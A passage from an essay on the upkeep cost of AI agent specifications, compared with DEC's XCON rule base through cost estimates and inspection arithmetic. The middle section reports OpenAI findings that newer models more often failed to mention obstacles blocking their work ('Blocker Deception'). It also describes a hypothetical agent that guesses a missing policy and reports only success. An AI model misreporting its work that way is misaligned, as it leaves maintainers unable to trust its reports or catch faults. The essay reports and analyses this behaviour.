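| 10% | 6 minutes | 600 | 60 | 0.03 |

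The largest workload is 200 times the smallest. Churn varies by a factor of five and the time per change by a factor of 40, so under these assumptions the time per change affects the workload much more. At six minutes per change, a specification with XCON's churn needs about two months of one person's time each year.

Real repairs would not all take the same time. If 90 percent of the 3,000 changes took six minutes and the other 10 percent took four hours, the total would be

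2,700 × 0.1 + 300 × 4 = 1,470 hours

or 0.8 of a person. The 300 difficult changes account for 82 percent of the work. If models make the easy repairs almost free, the yearly cost will depend mainly on how many changes require somebody to decide what the organization wants. Neither DEC's churn estimate nor the benchmark repairs give that number.

Quick reviews also let some mistakes through. If a reviewer wrongly approves 1 percent of the 3,000 repairs, 30 clauses become wrong each year, and the organization has to find them.

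### Who notices a stale specification

At DEC, a supervisor checked XCON's diagrams before technicians built the computer from them. A board without a slot or a drive without a cable would have been hard to overlook during assembly. AT&T had the same safeguard, since the factory could not assemble an invalid configuration.

The safeguard was imperfect. In 1979, the experts who tested R1 said they expected it to do better than human configurers, partly because people have lapses of attention. A valid but unnecessarily expensive layout could also have passed through the plant without causing trouble. Still, the people who received XCON's output had to use it, so many errors interfered with their work.

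Software often accepts a wrong result. If an agent refunds a card that the policy forbids, the payment can go through normally, and the customer has no reason to complain. The shop then depends on its checker, which may be out of date, or on the agent's own report to catch the error.

That report may leave out the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. On most other alignment tests, the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, as Mowshowitz also notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

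A missing file is a common sign of a stale specification, though OpenAI was not testing stale specifications. If a company moves its refund policy to another folder, an agent with the old location can't open it. The maintainers will learn of the fault if the agent reports the missing file, but not if it guesses the policy and reports only that the refund is complete.

In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code nearly always mentioned that its instructions conflicted with the existing code. How often agents report such conflicts seems to vary with the agent, the task and the instructions.

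The difference matters because an unreported fault keeps affecting new runs. If each affected run has an independent chance r of producing a report, the first report takes an average of 1/r affected runs, which is 1.25 runs when r is 80 percent and 20 when r is 5 percent. The real delay could be longer, because an agent that fails to report an obstacle once may well fail to report it every time.

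People who maintain agent specifications have better tools for catching some faults than DEC did. Every night, a program can compare the names in a specification with those in the current software and report a renamed field before any agent encounters it. The program can't detect that a manager has changed the refund limit if nothing it reads has been updated.

Finding that kind of fault may require people to inspect completed runs. An inspector has to examine about 300 randomly chosen runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 percent of them. At ten minutes each, that takes 50 hours. Monthly inspections would take 600 hours a year, ten times the lowest estimate of repair work for 6,000 clauses. Total maintenance work could therefore be substantial even if repairs took almost no time. It could also appear low if nobody inspected the runs, because unreported faults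 don't lead to repairs.

### When high churn is worth paying for

XCON's record also supports a more optimistic reading. DEC kept paying for the frequent rule changes, and the estimated savings far exceeded the likely cost of the first maintenance group.

Much of the churn came from product changes, which were also what made the program valuable. DEC and AT&T changed their products to sell more of them, and needed programs that could configure the new versions. A rule base with no churn might have meant that a company had no new products, or that its maintainers had stopped updating the rules.

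Upkeep also depends on the number of changes, not on how often the specification is used. At $100 an hour, maintaining 6,000 clauses costs $1.2 million a year in the most expensive case and $6,000 in the cheapest. XCON saved an estimated $2,000 or so per order, so 600 orders a year would cover the $1.2 million. An agent that saves a shop $5 per refund would have to handle 240,000 refunds a year to cover the $1.2 million, or 1,200 to cover the $6,000. XCON's example is therefore most encouraging for tasks that are common or expensive to get wrong. A small shop with the same policy and churn might do better to keep a person handling refunds.

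Rules need upkeep even without a formal specification. AT&T's paper guides and spreadsheets also went out of date. A shop that lowers its limit for automatic refunds has to tell its staff even if it doesn't use agents. The specification adds only the work of putting the new limit into a checker and confirming that it is right.
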